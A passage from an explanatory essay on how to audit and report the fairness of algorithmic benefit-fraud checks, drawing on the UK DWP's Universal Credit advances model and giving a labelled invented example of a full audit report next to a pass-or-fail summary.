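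Averages also hide repeated effects on the same people. When someone had made several requests, the department's statisticians picked one at random. This is a reasonable way to keep the observations independent, but it removes repeated flags from the results. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a claimant whose Universal Credit claim the department reviewed repeatedly although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. Her case concerns reviews of existing claims, not advances, and one account can't show how common the problem is. But the department completed 924,000 such reviews in 2024–25, and roughly 740,000 found no error. Claimants have two weeks to send evidence and may lose their payments if they miss the deadline. A count of people reviewed two, three or more times would show whether the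 same claimants keep facing this.

Interviews can help an auditor decide which consequences to count. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 people who had been through these reviews for *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, which they describe as the first empirical study of the scheme.

When a report doesn't mention a group, readers tend to assume the audit found no problem there. A report should therefore list the groups that were too small to judge, with the smallest gap the audit could have detected, and any tests the auditor planned but didn't run. The department does part of this well in its assessment of the advances model, explaining that it couldn't examine combinations of protected characteristics because it only had enough data to test age. Yet in the summary it reports "minimal concerns of discrimination", which is a strong conclusion to draw from one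 characteristic out of nine, especially when the results for that one were mixed.

The report should also say who chose and paid the auditor and what evidence the auditor saw. In August 2026 the IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed an inquiry into the advances model. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) explains that the department showed the IMA classified information, which persuaded the IMA that nationality was not a risk factor in the model and that the safeguards were effective. The IMA may be right about the safeguards, but outsiders can't check because the information is classified. Leaving nationality out of a model also doesn't guarantee equal results, and this model flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals.

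Finally, a report needs to state a remedy, such as retraining, and give a deadline so that readers can tell if it is late. It also needs to name whoever will check that the remedy was carried out.

### Two reports on the same data

Here is how an auditor might report on the invented fraud check, next to a pass-or-fail summary of the same claims. Details not in the earlier tables are also invented.

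| | Pass-or-fail summary | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| System and period | The agency's fraud check, 2026 | Version 3.1, threshold 60 out of 100, all 1,000 claims from January to June 2026. Staff investigated every flag |
| Auditor | An independent firm | The city's audit office chose and paid the firm, which took its cases from the full decision log |
| Honest people flagged | Not stated | Group A: 10 of about 720 (1.4%). Group B: 18 of about 180 (10%) |
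| Baseline | Not stated | If group made no difference, about 6 of these 28 people would be in group B, and rarely more than 10 |
| Missed fraud | Not stated | Estimates from a random check of half the unflagged claims. Group A: 10 (range 5 to 19). Group B: 14 (range 8 to 23) |
| Consequences for honest people | Not stated | Payments stopped for a median of 10 days in group A and 24 in group B. Four people in group B waited over 60 days |
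| Repeated errors | Not stated | Five of the 18 people in group B had faced an earlier wrongful investigation, and none of the 10 in group A |
| Too small to judge | Not stated | Group B has 15 honest claimants over 65. The system flagged none of them, but their true rate could be as high as 18% |
| Tests not run | Not stated | The auditor planned to compare disabled and non-disabled claimants, but the agency keeps no record of disability |
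| Repairs compared | None | Ignoring address history: 10 wrongful flags in group A and 8 in group B, with one more missed fraud. Matching the rates by flagging more of group A: 72 and 18 |
| Remedy | None | The agency stops the check now, removes address history by 1 March 2027 and repays lost benefits by 31 March. The same firm retests by 1 September |
| Result | 94.8% accurate, impact ratio 0.83: pass | Honest people in group B are about seven times as likely to face an investigation: fail until repaired |

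Both versions are accurate, but an agency that read only the summary would keep the system running.

The baseline row comes from a permutation test, which replaces Tomar's reruns because an auditor usually can't retrain a system that is already in use. When the auditor shuffles the group labels of the 900 honest claimants, fewer than 2% of shuffles put more than 10 of the 28 wrongly flagged people in group B, so chance is a very poor explanation for the actual count of 18.

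The retest matters because a repair that works on old claims may do less for new ones. Listing the rejected repair matters too, because it shows readers that the agency could have closed the gap without helping anyone.

A report like this should fit on a page, with the full counts in a file that other researchers can download. That file can also hold technical fields, such as which repairs gave identical predictions.

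### What a member of parliament asked for

In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked the Department for Work and Pensions on 9 October 2026 how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023. He also asked what proportion the department had upheld, and what the referral and outcome rates were for each protected characteristic. A good audit report would contain similar figures, giving the number of flags and the share that were correct, both broken down by group.

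The department replied on 22 October that it has no such models that "refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It then listed its other measures against fraud and noted that benefit fraud had fallen to 2.2%, from a peak of 3.0% in the year ending 2022. It gave none of the figures Spencer had requested.

The reply is consistent with how the advances model works, because the model sends a request to a caseworker for review, and a review isn't a fraud investigation. But the reply didn't mention the model, so a reader could easily think that no such software was checking claimants. A more helpful reply would have explained the distinction and pointed to the published assessment, which answers part of the question for one year.

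The wording will matter more if the department automates more of its checks. In November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose which Universal Credit claims to review, with staff still making the decisions. An audit report can avoid this kind of confusion by recording how many people the software flagged, how many of those a caseworker reviewed, how many faced an investigation, and how many lost money.

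### Privacy, secrecy, cost and legal exposure

Detailed tables can expose individuals. If a report states that the system wrongly flagged two of the three disabled claimants in a small town, their neighbours may know who they are. Leaving out the small number isn't always enough, because readers can work it out by subtraction if the report gives the total for the town and the figure for claimants without a disability. The auditor then has to merge small groups or leave out a second figure, and can give the complete table to a regulator in confidence. An agency that doesn't want to hold data on race can also ask a statistics office for group totals, as the Dutch student-grant auditors did.

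Fraud investigators have a different objection, that publication helps fraudsters. The department withheld an assessment of the advances model from early 2024 for this reason, and stated in its annual report that the results raised no immediate concerns. The Public Law Project later obtained the assessment through a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the assessment found "statistically significant" disparities related to age, disability, marital status and nationality. A fraudster could use a list of the model's inputs and its threshold, but would probably gain little from knowing how often the model wrongly flags people over 45. The department published a similar assessment in 2025 and kept using the model, which weakens the case for withholding the first.

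Tomar argues that the nine fields are cheap because they need one rerun and some extra calculations on data the organisation already holds. That is fair, but some of the additions cost more. The random check in the example covers 448 unflagged claims. At the $500 per investigation assumed earlier, it would cost $224,000, more than twice the $106,000 that the system's errors cost the agency and claimants together. A small agency should use a lighter check or a smaller sample and accept a wider range. A large agency can spread the expense over more claims, because the sample it needs hardly grows with the number of claims.

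Most of the other additions are records that an organisation should keep anyway, such as dates, versions and the number of days each payment stopped. An amendment to the EU's AI Act has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for some systems to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). An organisation in the EU that starts keeping these records now could have almost a year of results by the first date.

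The hardest objection to answer is that a published table of errors by group could help someone sue. An organisation that audits itself voluntarily may reasonably decide that it is safer not to look. That decision could still turn out badly, because a court may order it to hand over the underlying records anyway, and a judge may view an organisation more favourably if it found a problem and fixed it by a stated date. Lawmakers could reduce the disadvantage of reporting honestly by requiring the same report from every organisation that uses such systems, perhaps with a few months to fix problems before publication. Barring people from using the reports in court would go too far, since people wrongly rejected by a system often have no other evidence.
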